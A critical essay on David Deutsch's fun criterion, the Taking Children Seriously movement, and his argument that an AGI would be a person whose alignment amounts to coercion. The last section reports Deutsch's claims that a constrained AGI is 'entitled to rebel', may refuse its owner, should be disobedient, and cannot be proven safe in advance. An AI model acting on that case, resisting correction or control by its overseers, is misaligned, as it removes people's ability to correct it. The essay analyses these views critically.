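# The fun criterion and David Deutsch's case against aligning AGI

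## Popper's theory of knowledge and the movement against coercing children

The fun criterion is the physicist David Deutsch's rule for making choices rationally. Under this rule, a choice is rational only if the chooser shields none of their ideas from criticism by their other ideas, including ideas they can't put into words. The rule grew out of Taking Children Seriously, a movement that Deutsch built with the writer Sarah Fitz-Claridge from around 1990, which holds that children are full people and that adults should not coerce them. Deutsch has since applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that creates explanations as people do. He thinks such a program would be a person and that forcing human goals on it would be wrong. All of these ideas start from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of how knowledge grows.

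### Guessing, criticising and the bucket

Popper's view is called critical rationalism. It holds that people meet a problem, guess at a solution (Popper's "conjecture"), look for errors in the guess, and keep it as long as it survives. No source of ideas has authority, so it doesn't matter whether a guess comes from a professor or a five-year-old. In science the criticism is often an experiment. A failed prediction can show that a theory is false, but a successful one can't prove it true, because the theory may still fail in a case nobody has tested.

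This rests on fallibilism, the view that any idea may be mistaken and that none can be finally justified. Deutsch (1997) distinguishes fallibilism from the view that nobody knows anything. He holds that people do come to know truths about the world, and that their theories can get objectively truer, but that they can't tell which of their present beliefs are wrong. Feeling sure is no guide, since people were once certain that the Earth was flat and that women should be subservient. The rules Deutsch wants in science, politics and the family are therefore rules for handling a conflict of ideas when one's own side may be mistaken.

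Popper denied that anyone learns by passively collecting information through the senses, a view he called the bucket theory of the mind. He held that what people notice depends on what they already expect, so a learner has to make a guess before experience can correct it. In a passage that Fitz-Claridge quotes from *The Myth of the Framework*, Popper rejects the whole idea of "instruction from without". A child who says "goed", for example, has probably never heard an adult use the word, and must have guessed a rule about past tenses that now needs correcting.

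### From Popper to parenting

Deutsch treats educational theory as applied epistemology, that is, as the theory of knowledge put to work. His inference runs roughly as follows.

1. All learning is a creative act of the learner. This covers old knowledge as well as discoveries, because a mind has no way to tell an idea that is new to the world from one that is new only to itself. A pupil who comes to understand a theorem has to build it again from guesses.
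2. Moral ideas, and ideas that a person holds without being able to state them, grow in the same way as scientific ones.
3. Any idea may be wrong, including a parent's firmest conviction about what is good for a child.
4. When parent and child disagree, then, neither can know in advance which of them is mistaken. Criticism is the only way to find out.
5. A parent who settles the matter by force cuts the criticism off. If the parent was wrong, the mistake survives and the parent never hears of it. If the parent was right, the child has learned to obey and still lacks the reason.

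The argument makes a good case that coercion does harm that parents usually overlook, but it doesn't show that parents should never coerce. Fallibilism applies to the child's ideas too, and some mistakes, most obviously fatal ones, prevent any further correction. To rule out coercion altogether, Deutsch needs either the claim that its harm always outweighs its benefit or a separate moral premise. He supplies the moral premise in Naval Ravikant's interview *The Deutsch Files III* (2024). He says the reason for freer education is that children are people and have rights, not that it might produce geniuses. He compares them to someone with a day left to live, who has rights whether or not they are about to have a brilliant idea.

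Fitz-Claridge recalls that she sought out every Popperian she could find in the movement's early days, and that none agreed with Deutsch's conclusion. One or two were open to the idea that moral knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, but few if any would extend this to unconscious ideas. None accepted that a child who learns something already known is creating knowledge in the same sense as a discoverer. Some answered that children are children, which she rightly calls circular. This is one side's memory of old arguments, and she adds that Deutsch's books have since persuaded a number of Popperians. Popper's own views do not fully support either side. He dreamed of a school where nobody has to listen to unwanted answers to unasked questions, but he also wanted heavy regulation of television to protect the young.

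### How the movement began

Fitz-Claridge had reached the practical conclusion without this theory. In 1988, pregnant with her first child in London, she looked for parents who shared her view that children have as much right to run their lives as adults do. She writes in *How did Taking Children Seriously start?* that she found none, even among radical home educators. An American she wrote to knew Deutsch and suggested that the two meet, since they had "the same educational philosophy". Deutsch invited her to Oxford and told her to read Popper's *Objective Knowledge*.

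In 1992 she started a paper journal for home-educating families in London. Some subscribers grew angry when she would not print their articles in favour of coercion, and she renamed the journal *Taking Children Seriously* at the suggestion of a friend, Kolya Wolf. Deutsch and Wolf began writing for it. An email list followed in November 1994. Deutsch thought parents would not be interested in a list and did not join until 1996.

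Because she came to the movement this way, Fitz-Claridge objects when people treat it as a deduction from Popper. She says that parents can take their children seriously without having heard of him, and that those who equate the practice with the epistemology can end up with a "hyperrational" perversion of it that lacks commitment and love. A former contributor who still accepts Popper's epistemology gives a harsher warning. On a page also titled *Taking Children Seriously*, this writer advises against reading certain earlier articles on the approach, because they can trick people into hurting their children, and tells parents not to follow any idea that their intuition still resists.

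### What it asks of parents

The movement defines coercion very broadly. In her welcome message to the email list, Fitz-Claridge (1994) counted hitting and ordering about, but also scolding, time-outs, withholding sweets, walking out of the room and making sad faces at the child. Holding a child back also counts if it lasts longer than it takes to say "that's hot!". Deutsch also defines coercion psychologically, as acting on one want while an incompatible want is still active in one's mind. Fitz-Claridge didn't expect parents to avoid coercion entirely. She treated a lapse as a fault in the parent's own makeup, to be noticed and worked on like any other error. In *A chat about Taking Children Seriously* (2002), she asks only that parents try to make it possible to correct whatever turns out to be wrong.

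Deutsch still wants parents to be involved with their children, or as he puts it in the 2024 interview, "coercion off, not interaction off". Parents are supposed to think constantly about what the child might enjoy, want to know or want to be warned about, and to say so when they disagree. When wants clash, the family looks for a "common preference", which is a solution that everyone involved likes better than what they first had in mind, not a compromise in which each side gives something up.

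*Taking Children Seriously* (Friedman, 2003), a journalist's sympathetic but unconvinced account, gives an example from Annette Abma, who ran discussion lists on non-coercive parenting. Jane, aged four, won't brush her teeth because it hurts. If her mother insists, Jane has to make sense of the conflict, and may decide that brushing is meant to hurt or that her own feelings don't count. Her mother could instead look into why it hurts and buy a softer brush. If Jane still refuses, there is mouthwash or tooth-cleaning gum. The parents Friedman describes maintain that a non-coercive solution always exists. Perhaps it does, but parents may not find it in time.

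Fitz-Claridge would grab a child who runs into traffic, as she would want a friend to grab her. She distinguishes this from ordinary parental force because the parent is acting on a reasonable guess about what the child wants, and the child will be relieved a moment later. If the grab upsets the child, it may be coercion, but by mistake. This seems right for traffic, but the same reasoning permits force wherever a parent can presume consent. It also offers little help with a child who understands the question, has heard the arguments and still wants to do the dangerous thing.

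### Two objections from Naval Ravikant

Ravikant, an investor who admires Deutsch's philosophy, pressed him on that kind of child in the 2024 interview. He said that some acts are irreversible, and that a child may not grasp the consequences of unprotected sex, a small crime or a dose of fentanyl. He argued that if persuasion fails, the parent surely has to step in by force.

Deutsch answered that every danger on the list is already a notorious problem, even though society permits almost unlimited force against children to prevent it. Millions still take drugs, for example. For his objection to work, Ravikant would also need a theory of why treating children as people would make the dangers worse. Deutsch's own theory is that such harms come from a lack of knowledge, which the child has to create, and that coercion interferes with creating it. He added that nobody could emancipate children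 overnight by decree.

The first part of this reply is weaker than it sounds. Road deaths under a speed limit don't show that the limit saves nobody. We need to know how many more children would come to harm without force, and the failures of the present system don't show that. A society's drug policy may well fail, but a parent who takes a pill out of a child's hand usually stops the child from taking that pill. Deutsch is right that his critics need a theory, but they have a simple one, which is that a single dose of fentanyl can kill a child before the child has learned anything from it. Deutsch needs a theory too, because showing that coercion often fails doesn't show that doing without it fails less.

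Aaron Stupple, a physician who is raising five children on the movement's principles, defends the second claim in Tim Ferriss's podcast *Naval Ravikant and Aaron Stupple*. He argues that rules drive children to hide things from their parents, and that children listen more willingly to a parent who never acts as an enforcer. This is plausible for teenagers and drugs, but weaker for a toddler at the top of the stairs. When members of the email list objected that young children's brains aren't ready to reason about danger, Fitz-Claridge (1994) dismissed the claim as pseudoscience in *Running into the street*, which does not refute it. Her better answer was that small children tend to stay close to parents they trust, and that parents can show them dangers before they can talk.

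Ravikant's second objection was that young brains are more plastic, so a child who skips reading, maths or music may find them much harder to learn later, and whole fields may become inaccessible. Deutsch said he had nothing against the idea that the brain's hardware works better in youth, but didn't think it relevant. He argued that fluent piano playing is something the parent wants, that the list of such wants is endless, and that nobody grows up proficient at everything on it. In his view, children without a teacher directing them still use their plasticity, on what they themselves think best.

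This argument works well against a crowded curriculum, but much less well against making children learn to read, because reading is a way into nearly everything else a child might later want, including the means of criticising what their parents told them. If the window is real, a choice made at six can't be undone at twenty, which ought to worry a fallibilist. Deutsch leaves open the factual question of whether it is real for reading and arithmetic. Fitz-Claridge's own history supports him a little. She started school at four, failed to learn to read there, and taught herself at eight or nine on a long car journey.

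Ravikant told Ferriss that he has adopted 30 to 50 percent of the approach at home, and he still insists on maths and reading. Stupple replied in the same conversation that even if a subject is essential, parents still have to decide how to get a child to learn it. He said that forcing a child to do maths just makes doing anything else less attractive, and that there are many ways to make maths fun.

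### Outcomes and the current debate

Stupple's book *The Sovereign Child*, written with Logan Chipkin, is the movement's main recent statement. His children have no bedtimes, no limits on screens or sweets, and no obligation to brush their teeth. Ferriss asked whether any group of children had been brought up this way over 15 or 20 years, and how they had turned out. Stupple knew a few individuals but no such group. In 2003 Friedman had heard that the first children raised this way from infancy were just reaching their teens. They would now be in their thirties, so a study could in principle follow them up, but neither Stupple nor the book's reviewers point to one. Ravikant told Ferriss that unschooled children need only about a year to catch up when they decide to go to college. He gave no source, and Ferriss pointed out that parents who choose unschooling may be unusually capable.

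The movement once collected data on parents. In *The Taking Children Seriously survey*, Fitz-Claridge and Deutsch (1997) asked people online which of sixteen things, from vaccination to saying thank you, were important enough to force on a distressed child. Of the 318 who gave usable replies, 78 percent gave a set of answers that nobody else gave. Even among the most coercive respondents, who ticked ten or more items, no item was ticked by everyone. This counts against the common belief that sensible parents use force only over the things that obviously matter. But the replies weren't random, since the average respondent differed from the majority pattern on about five items, rather than the eight expected by chance. Deutsch conceded that the sample was no guide to the general population, and the survey did not measure how the children fared.

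Reviewers of *The Sovereign Child* mostly argue about doctrine. Sam Kuypers, in *Beyond rules* (2025), thinks the book's best argument is that enforcing rules damages trust between parent and child. He likes the story of a daughter who refused to have a painful splinter removed. Her parents were close to using force when a friend suggested an anaesthetic cream under a bandage, and the splinter came out on its own. He objects to the book's talk of "letting" children do things, as though parents had the authority to forbid them. Kuypers discloses funding from the book's publisher. Francine Lucidon, in her *Book review of The Sovereign Child* (2025), is more critical. She thinks the family anecdotes turn a view of children into a set of parenting tips, that fallibility gets too little space, and that publishing stories about one's own children invades their privacy. Both reviews appeared on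 the movement's website, and Lucidon has written for it before.

Stupple's main answer to Ferriss was that the question about outcomes is the wrong one. Feminists argued that women had the right to run their own lives, not that doing so would make them happier. Deutsch similarly wrote in 1997 that argument, but not experiment, could refute the theory of Taking Children Seriously. That is reasonable for the moral claim, but the movement has also made factual claims. Friedman quotes Fitz-Claridge writing that children raised without coercion do not have tantrums, steal, lie or drink bleach, which anyone could check. The comparison with women also assumes the point in dispute. Opponents of women's liberation were wrong about the abilities of adults, whereas how far a two-year-old can weigh reasons is still unsettled. Stupple himself told Ferriss that with little children "explaining in words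 rarely works".

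## What the fun criterion says and how it judges a choice

Deutsch's rule for choosing began as an answer to a narrower question from members of the Taking Children Seriously email list, who wanted to know exactly what coercion is. The definition he gave them also covers adults who are alone, with nobody forcing them to do anything.

### Coercion as a conflict between live wants

In a December post, Deutsch (2000) wrote that people are under coercion if and only if they have incompatible wants and are acting on one of them while another is "active". A list member had suggested that "active" must mean "preferred". Deutsch answered that someone who does one thing while physically able to do another must have preferred what they did, since that is more or less what the word means. In this sense, a child who does the chores because the alternative is no dinner prefers the chores. Some people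 defend this arrangement by saying that everyone faces such choices all day long. Deutsch thinks they are wrong to consider only which preferences the child satisfied and ignore what is going on in the child's mind.

An active want is a mental process under way at the moment of acting. Deutsch compares it to being pleased about an election. Someone who says "yes, I'm pleased" may be feeling pleasure right then, or may only be reporting a conclusion they reached earlier. Wants can differ in the same way. When Deutsch buys something for $10, he prefers the item to the money, but if asked, he would say that he'd like to keep the $10 as well. That want is only stored, and nothing in his mind is pursuing it, so it does no harm. If he regrets the purchase or feels guilty about it as he hands over the money, the incompatible want is active, and he is in a state of coercion.

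Most people have many stored wants of this kind. Deutsch told Naval Ravikant that he would certainly learn more languages if he could do it by snapping his fingers, but he isn't interested enough to put in the work. He doesn't seem to suffer from leaving this want unmet.

In an earlier post, *what sort of conflict is coercion*, Deutsch (1996) compared ideas to computer programs, which can sit in memory without running. His example was a former socialist who now votes Conservative. He can still accurately describe how a cut in unemployment benefit would once have made him sad and angry, but if the thought no longer makes him feel that way, the old idea is present but inactive. If he still feels some of the old rage, and an urge to vote Labour as he votes Conservative, he is coerced. Deutsch also allows trade-offs. A voter who sees merits in both parties and judges the Conservatives better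 on balance decides wholeheartedly, as long as no impulse to mark the other box is still active when he votes.

Coercion in this sense can happen without a perpetrator. A falling rock that breaks someone's leg can coerce them, because the pain takes over while their wish to continue a pleasant train of thought is still active. Deutsch thought such cases were negligible compared with the coercion caused by people, especially parents, but he offered no evidence for this. He suggested the term "fractured integrity" for readers who disliked his use of "coercion".

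### From a state of mind to a rule of method

Deutsch gave a later and broader version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *David Deutsch* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 31 January 2022). He said that a brain holds several kinds of knowledge. Some is explicit, like an exercise book's instruction to do a set number of repetitions and power through. Some is inexplicit, like the grammar that lets us reject a sentence even when we can't say what is wrong with it. We are conscious of some of our ideas and unconscious of others, and some come from our genes. Deutsch counts all of this as knowledge because he defines knowledge as information with causal power.

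He then argues that each of these kinds contains both truth and error. None should therefore have a permanent veto over the others, and a person who dismisses one without considering it may be throwing away something they need. He told Patel that people go wrong whenever they protect one kind of idea from being challenged or replaced, and the fun criterion is his name for refusing to protect any kind in this way. It applies Popper's denial that any source of ideas has authority to the ideas in one person's mind.

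The argument depends on treating feelings as ideas that can be right or wrong. *What do you mean by 'theory'?*, a glossary on the website of the Taking Children Seriously movement, uses "theory" for unconscious states of mind as well as stated beliefs. It is easy to see how fear can be wrong, because it includes an expectation that something bad will happen, but harder to see what tiredness or a low mood would be mistaken about.

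The name "fun criterion" seems to be much newer than the definition of coercion. Neither the 1996 post nor the 2000 post uses it. Deutsch probably posted his YouTube video *What is the "Fun Criterion"?* in 2019 or 2020, since a July 2025 copy of the YouTube page for a talk from the RSA (2015) lists it among the suggested videos as five years old. He may have used the name earlier in conversation, but there is no good reason to date it to the 1990s.

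The two versions differ because coercion is a state that someone is in at a particular moment, whereas the ban on shielding is a rule about how to treat one's ideas over time. They are easy to confuse, and Deutsch partly does so himself. He also described fun to Patel as the creation of knowledge while the different kinds of knowledge are "all in harmony with each other", which sounds like the absence of coercion. But a person can satisfy one version and not the other. A zealot who has silenced every doubt feels no conflict, so he isn't coerced by the 2000 definition, yet he is shielding his creed from criticism. A student who sits an exam while badly wanting to leave is coerced, but she may take that wish seriously and intend to work out afterwards what it was about. The difference matters because the ban on shielding is much easier to defend than the demand for harmony.

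### An exercise plan that its owner dreads

Deutsch and Patel discussed the example of exercise. To add some detail, suppose Ruth has bought a book and read in it that she should run five kilometres every morning. She believes its claims about her heart, but she wakes up each day dreading the run and can't say why.

She could follow the book's advice to ignore how she feels and force herself to run. This fails Deutsch's test even if running is good for her, because she has ruled out her feelings as a source of criticism in advance. Her dread might come from the start of a knee injury, or from boredom that will make her give up by March, but under the book's rule neither can count against the plan. Deutsch complained to Patel about theories of this kind, which define the activity as good and treat the suffering as irrelevant. He thinks they lead to stasis as well as suffering, because people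 who hold them have no way to reach a better theory.

Staying in bed would also fail the fun criterion, although people often think the criterion recommends it. Ruth would be acting on her dread without addressing her reasons for running. The dread may be mistaken. Perhaps it comes from school sports days, when other children laughed at her, and nobody is going to laugh at her now. She won't find that out if she acts on the dread without examining it. She will probably also feel guilty, which would make this a case of coercion, like that of the regretful shopper.

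Deutsch wants her to treat the conflict as a problem and guess at a solution, as a scientist would with two theories that can't both be true. She might guess that she hates being watched. That suggests running after dark, swimming, or playing badminton with a friend who plays no better than she does. She tries one of these. If the dread goes away and she still gets the exercise she wanted, she has met both objections. If the dread persists, her guess was wrong and she needs another. Running half the distance wouldn't solve the problem, because she would dread it just as much and it would do less for her heart. But she might end up happily running the original five kilometres, having learned that what she feared doesn't happen.

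Ruth is looking for a one-person equivalent of the "common preference" that the Taking Children Seriously movement wants families to find. The movement's *My Taking Children (and myself!) Seriously story* stresses that such a solution is a new idea, which "did not exist at the outset".

Deutsch also departs here from the usual theory of rational choice, in which the chooser ranks a given set of options. The economist Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, notes that such theories usually assume a complete and correctly specified model of the decision. He studies decision trees that grow in ways the chooser can't fully model in advance. So decision theory can accept that new options matter and that nobody can list them beforehand. Deutsch goes further in *Reason Is Fun*, his podcast with Lulie Tanett, who works on critical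 rationalism. They present decision-making as creative thinking and call it a misconception that people decide by analysing data.

### Pain, pleasure and the experience machine

Patel pointed out that a first visit to the gym is unpleasant and that people come to enjoy it once they understand what they are doing. Deutsch agreed and said this shows why fun can't mean the absence of pain. A runner's burning legs may be part of what she enjoys. In his 1996 post, he made a similar point about a rockfall or a mugger, which would ruin most people's day but might be just what a thrill-seeking mountaineer or a policeman needed. In his view, whether such an experience is good or bad depends on what is happening in the person's other ideas at the time.

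Deutsch treats fun as a kind of criticism rather than an emotion. "This isn't fun" is an objection to a plan, meaning that the planner is arbitrarily favouring one kind of knowledge over another. The planner can reply that the activity isn't fun yet, or that it could be made fun. If neither is true, Deutsch counts that as a reason to stop. So Ruth can put up with an awkward first month of running, as long as she is prepared to conclude from it that running isn't for her. He contrasts this with "no pain, no gain", which anyone can apply mechanically by checking whether something hurts.

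Patel also asked about the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which a person can enter a virtual world that is better than the real one in every way, and will forget that it is virtual. Deutsch said he would not enter, though the fun criterion might seem to favor it, because he would refuse any world that required erasing his memory of this one. He argued that the physics inside couldn't be the true physics, because nobody knows the true laws yet, so he would spend his time on a finite puzzle that somebody had designed to manipulate him. Meanwhile, things would be going wrong outside, and eventually the computer would lose power.

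The power cut is a practical worry that Nozick could stipulate away, and the point about physics will mostly persuade people who care about physics. The memory loss fits the criterion best, because someone who forgets the real world loses, by design, the ideas they would need to criticise the artificial one. But this doesn't show that life in the machine would fail the test from the inside. The person there might have no conflicting wants and shield no ideas from criticism, because the designer removed the awkward ideas beforehand. To explain what is wrong with that life, Deutsch has to apply his rule to how people got their ideas as well as to how they treat them now. He could reasonably do this, but he didn't mention it to Patel.

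### Vagueness, circularity and hidden ideas

Deutsch admits he can't define fun precisely. He thinks nobody could without a satisfactory theory of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and probably a better theory of creativity. He guesses that a full account would have to go "about seven levels below" the present one. This isn't a serious problem in itself, since people use many good concepts before they can define them. Deutsch needs a criterion clear enough to produce useful objections, and an objection like "you have decided in advance that your dread doesn't count" is clear enough.

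The vagueness is a bigger problem when people disagree about a case. Suppose Ruth thinks about her dread for ten minutes, decides that it is silly, and goes running. She may have considered an objection and rejected it, or she may have shielded the plan from it. Deutsch says that the content of the ideas should decide, but people who disagree about whether she was right to run will probably also disagree about whether the content decided. If "shielding" just means failing to consider an idea as rationally as one should, then the criterion is circular, because it defines rational choices as the ones people make rationally. Hindsight carries a similar risk, since one can always explain a bad outcome by saying that the person must have been ignoring something.

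The older definition helps a little, because whether a process of regret is running in someone's brain is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on whether the regret is reasonable. But that definition only identifies conflict, and we still need a reason to think that acting in conflict is irrational. When a list member asked in 1996 what irrationality is, Deutsch called it an excellent question and asked whether any Popperians could offer a good working definition. The ban on shielding is better understood as his later attempt at one. It isn't empty, because some cases are clear. For example, a rule to "ignore how you feel" shields a plan from objections whether or not the plan is good.

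It is also hard for people to tell whether they are following the rule. Deutsch wrote in 1996 that a person can decide on one thing while acting on its rival, and he told Patel that parents might list ten traits that affect how they treat a child and be unaware of another thousand. If so, nobody can check that they have considered all of their ideas. Deutsch and Tanett devote much of an episode to mental blocks, or "hangups", and to how people get back to thinking creatively. Tanett raises her own difficulty in deciding when to go into feelings she has been resisting and when to analyse the problem instead, and the criterion alone does not settle this.

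The best reply is probably to treat choices as Popper treated theories. A person can discover that they have been shielding an idea from criticism but can never prove that they haven't. On this reading, the criterion helps people find particular mistakes, but someone's report that a choice feels fine doesn't justify much confidence in the choice.

### Habits, duties and deadlines

Many people enjoy smoking or a fourth hour of scrolling. Deutsch and Tanett distinguish "mindless fun" from the kind the criterion requires, which deals with many such cases. For example, a smoker who changes the subject whenever anyone mentions cancer is shielding the habit from criticism. Deutsch also told Ravikant that "do what you like" is useless advice, because people already do what they like unless someone stops them.

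It is harder to say what is wrong with a smoker who has read the statistics, thought about them, and smokes wholeheartedly. By the criterion he may be choosing rationally. Perhaps he is, and Deutsch can add that a rational person can still be mistaken. But this verdict is in tension with another of Deutsch's arguments. He warned Patel against subordinating short-term goals to a long-term one, because people can correct a short-term mistake within months but may not discover that a fifty-year goal was wrong until it is too late. That is a good argument against miserable careers, but for slow harms it supports the opposite conclusion, because today's cigarette doesn't feel like a mistake and the smoker may not discover that it was one until he has a tumour thirty years later. The explicit knowledge in a medical study is his only early warning, so he has good reason to give it more weight than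 his enjoyment, which the criterion allows but doesn't require.

Deutsch counts moral ideas among the ideas that need to be considered, so the fun criterion doesn't excuse me from a duty just because I would rather avoid it. In the $10 example, the buyer's stored wish is to keep both the money and the item while behaving morally. Deutsch and Tanett contrast "shoulds" with a non-coercive version of morality, and one part of that discussion is titled "Wants rest on morality!" Suppose I have promised to help a friend move house and would now rather stay at home. On this view I also want to keep my promises, and if I break this one I'm shielding my laziness from that want. If I keep it but resent helping, I'm coerced, and I should look for a better way to help or a reason to be glad to help this way.

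The fun criterion can rule out cheating for people who already care about their promises, but not for someone who cheats his friends and has no idea in his head that objects to it. Other people can criticise him, and if he refuses to listen, he is shielding his ideas from their criticism. That might violate the criterion, but Deutsch states it as a rule about the kinds of knowledge in a single brain. Either way, cheating is wrong mainly because of what it does to the friends. So the criterion looks at best like a necessary condition for choosing well, and Deutsch needs other moral premises, such as the claim about rights that he uses for children.

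Deadlines are the hardest case for Deutsch. Deutsch and Tanett use needle phobia as an example of conflicting wants. Someone who wants a vaccination but is terrified of needles can often find a way round the conflict in a few weeks, such as a numbing cream or a patient nurse, but someone just bitten by a rabid dog can't wait that long. The movement's glossary applies the word "coercionist" even to people who merely think that some problems are inherently insoluble without coercion, but a critic only needs to claim that some solutions arrive too late.

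Deutsch comes closest to an answer in a remark to Patel about dangerous research. He said that working out which knowledge to look for first is itself part of research, so scientists might reasonably study how to make laboratories more secure before doing risky experiments. That helps with dangers people can foresee, but not with the case of the person with the bite, who should have the injection while still afraid. By the 2000 definition, that person is then coerced, and by the 1996 post they are in an irrational state, which seems the wrong way to judge a sensible decision. The rule of method handles the case better, because the person can take the fear seriously, judge that there is no time to resolve it, have the injection, and look for a better way to deal with needles before the next dose.

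Some philosophers would handle unresolved moral conflicts by giving each rival moral theory a probability. Suppose someone is 80 percent confident that eating meat is harmless and 20 percent confident that it is a grave wrong. They multiply how bad each theory says the act would be by their confidence in the theory, and may well give up meat because of a view they think is probably false. Deutsch objects to assigning the probabilities in the first place. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Deutsch, Walker describes the position Deutsch opposes as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. Patel asked him how he would describe a successful new test of a theory that was already the best available. Deutsch said that the test would add to the repertoire of arguments against the theory's rivals, and that he would say this instead of talking about increased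 credence. In the meat example, his approach is to look for an argument that defeats one of the moral theories, or for a meal that neither theory condemns. He has a point that the 80 and the 20 are usually invented, and that multiplying them does nothing to improve either theory. But the person still has to eat, and if they haven't ruled out either theory by dinner, the calculation at least takes account of how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Deutsch's voter also weighs opposing merits before deciding wholeheartedly, and Deutsch doesn't explain how the voter should weigh them.

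## Deutsch's case that an AGI would be a person and alignment would be coercion

Deutsch doesn't think it matters whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon, so his views about how people may treat each other apply to an AGI as well. He made this case in "Creative Blocks", an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carries in abridged form. The fuller version is Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, written for a 2019 collection of essays on AI. Combining the two gives this argument:

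1. People create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. No other method exists, so an artificial thinker would have to work in basically the same way.
2. A program that can do this is a person. Excluding it because it contains no carbon would be a kind of racism.
3. A person's goals are ideas too. People make them in the course of thinking, and can correct them like any other idea.
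4. Someone who fixes a goal in a mind from outside, so that the mind can't revise it, therefore disables part of its thinking.
5. Doing this to a person is wrong in the way that slavery and brainwashing are wrong, or bringing up a child to be incapable of choosing a path in life.
6. The victim is entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some victims will.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can create any explanation that can be created. He told Patel that this claim has a hardware part and a software part. The hardware part is that a brain can run any program another computer can, given enough time and memory, and that people can use any faster machine to speed up their own thinking. The software part is that humans could grasp any concept. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes passages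 from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he argues that a realm only superhumans could explain would be no better than a realm of gods.

In the same book he guesses that "every AI is a person", using "AI" for what he now calls AGI. It seems to him that humans acquired consciousness and the other attributes of personhood in a single jump. He knows of no good argument that any of these attributes can exist without the rest, so he tentatively assumes that none can.

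Some of the forum's readers weren't convinced. One pointed out that a child in kindergarten could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without knowing what they were for, so being able to run every computation isn't the same as being able to understand everything. Another said that if humans had a blind spot, they couldn't notice it. These are good objections to the claim that human understanding has no limits, but the case for AGI rights doesn't depend on that claim. A program that created explanations as well as an average ten-year-old does would be a person by Deutsch's test, even if some truths were beyond both of them. He needs the stronger claim only to argue that no AGI could be to us as we are to insects.

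Deutsch thinks animals fail the test. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle without having seen another cat do it. This looks a lot like a guess followed by an experiment. Deutsch answered that a cat's genes contain a sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, just as a wolf can dodge trees it has never seen. In Conversations with Tyler (2021), he told the economist Tyler Cowen about wild gorillas that learn a complicated way of opening a nut. When an injury disables a gorilla's thumb, one of the other movements becomes pointless, but the gorilla still makes it every time. A person who kept doing something useless would at least have an explanation for it, though perhaps a stupid one.

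Even if Deutsch is right about cats and gorillas, that doesn't settle how much they matter morally. He accepts that there can be reasons to protect beings that aren't people from harm. But most of us think hurting a cat is wrong because it hurts the cat, whether or not the cat has theories. If that's right, it also matters whether a machine can be hurt, not just whether it is a person.

An argument for AGI rights can also be made without Popper. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the premise that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way. An AI could have no relevant differences from humans, and it would then deserve similar consideration. The argument leaves open which differences are relevant, so somebody who rejects Deutsch's theory of knowledge may still have to accept that some AIs would have rights. His theory matters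 more for the claims about goals in steps 3 and 4.

### A chess player that may refuse

Deutsch illustrates those claims with chess. Any position has a finite tree of possible continuations, far too big to search completely, and a chess program looks for a branch that ends in checkmate or at least a draw. He says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's search more tightly to branches likely to reach that goal. This leaves out faster hardware, but the omission doesn't undermine his point. The program can't consider whether winning is worthwhile, because its designers made it strong by excluding such thoughts.

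An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decline to play, switch mid-game from the winning continuation to the most interesting one, or invent a new game. If its owner threatened to punish it, it might comply or rebel. To make it think like a chess program, the owner would have to attach a promised reward or a threat to every branch of its thinking. Deutsch believes this would poison its creativity, as it does in humans.

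Deutsch's moral objection applies only to a program that creates explanations. He calls setting out to build a chess program "a wonderful thing", and he doesn't object to directing other present-day AI. He writes that such an AI is not a mentally disabled AGI, so aiming its processes more narrowly at some predetermined criterion doesn't harm it. Giving humiliating tasks to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, may be weird, but he doesn't think it is immoral. On this view, a company that trains a chatbot to refuse to help with weapons wrongs nobody.

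It's less clear that a fixed goal disables thought as badly as Deutsch says. People didn't choose to feel hunger and can't switch it off, yet they still think well. Deutsch's best reply is in the 2012 essay, where he lists among the brain's unique powers its ability to understand that obeying its own instincts can be morally wrong. A hunger striker, for example, overrules an inborn goal. So Deutsch's objection has to be to goals that a mind can't overrule, and it doesn't matter much whether those goals came from outside.

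### Training to a test

Developers usually build an AI by defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. Deutsch thinks they will have to abandon this method to build an AGI. In *Creative blocks*, he argues that nobody can specify what distinguishes human brains in the way programmers can specify everything else they want a program to do. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, another LessWrong discussion of the essay, includes his example of a program that can produce new explanations of dark matter. We can't list the acceptable outputs in advance, because whoever wrote the list would already have created the explanations.

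Deutsch makes a similar argument about disobedience. Introductory books call the computer a TOM, or Totally Obedient Moron, and he wants the opposite, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", or DATA. But a developer can't train a program to be disobedient, just as a school can't teach disobedience through compulsory lessons with a test at the end of term. Turing's test, in which a program tries to pass for human in conversation, doesn't help either, because a program that fools the judges for longer isn't necessarily closer to being a person.

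The dark matter example proves less than Deutsch needs. Mathematicians can check proofs they could never have found, and astronomers can test a new theory against galaxies nobody has measured yet. A developer could reward a program for passing checks like these without knowing beforehand what would pass. Deutsch's better argument is that the checks must also be open to criticism. Scientists sometimes decide that a test was bad or that they were asking the wrong question, and a program designed only to maximize its score has no reason to do this.

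That bears on what the finished program must be able to do, but it doesn't show that training to a test could never produce such a program. Deutsch's own account of human origins suggests that a similar process once did. He thinks bigger and better brains spread because they helped people preserve their culture, which benefited their genes. This process produced minds that can question any goal, although it didn't select for questioning goals.

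### What nobody can prove in advance

Deutsch thinks nobody can guarantee, before an AGI is switched on, that it will never decide to harm people. He argues that the whole space of ideas must be open to an AGI, so nobody should be able to know beforehand which ideas it will never contemplate. Even if the program is deterministic, as he is willing to assume, there is no way to prove from its initial state what it won't eventually think, short of running it.

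Popper gave a reason to expect this when he argued that anyone who could predict the content of a future discovery would already have made it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a follower of Deutsch, restates Popper's argument. Deutsch told Cowen that chapter 37 of a book on dogs can tell you what a dog will do in some situation, but the same chapter would be blank in a book on humans.

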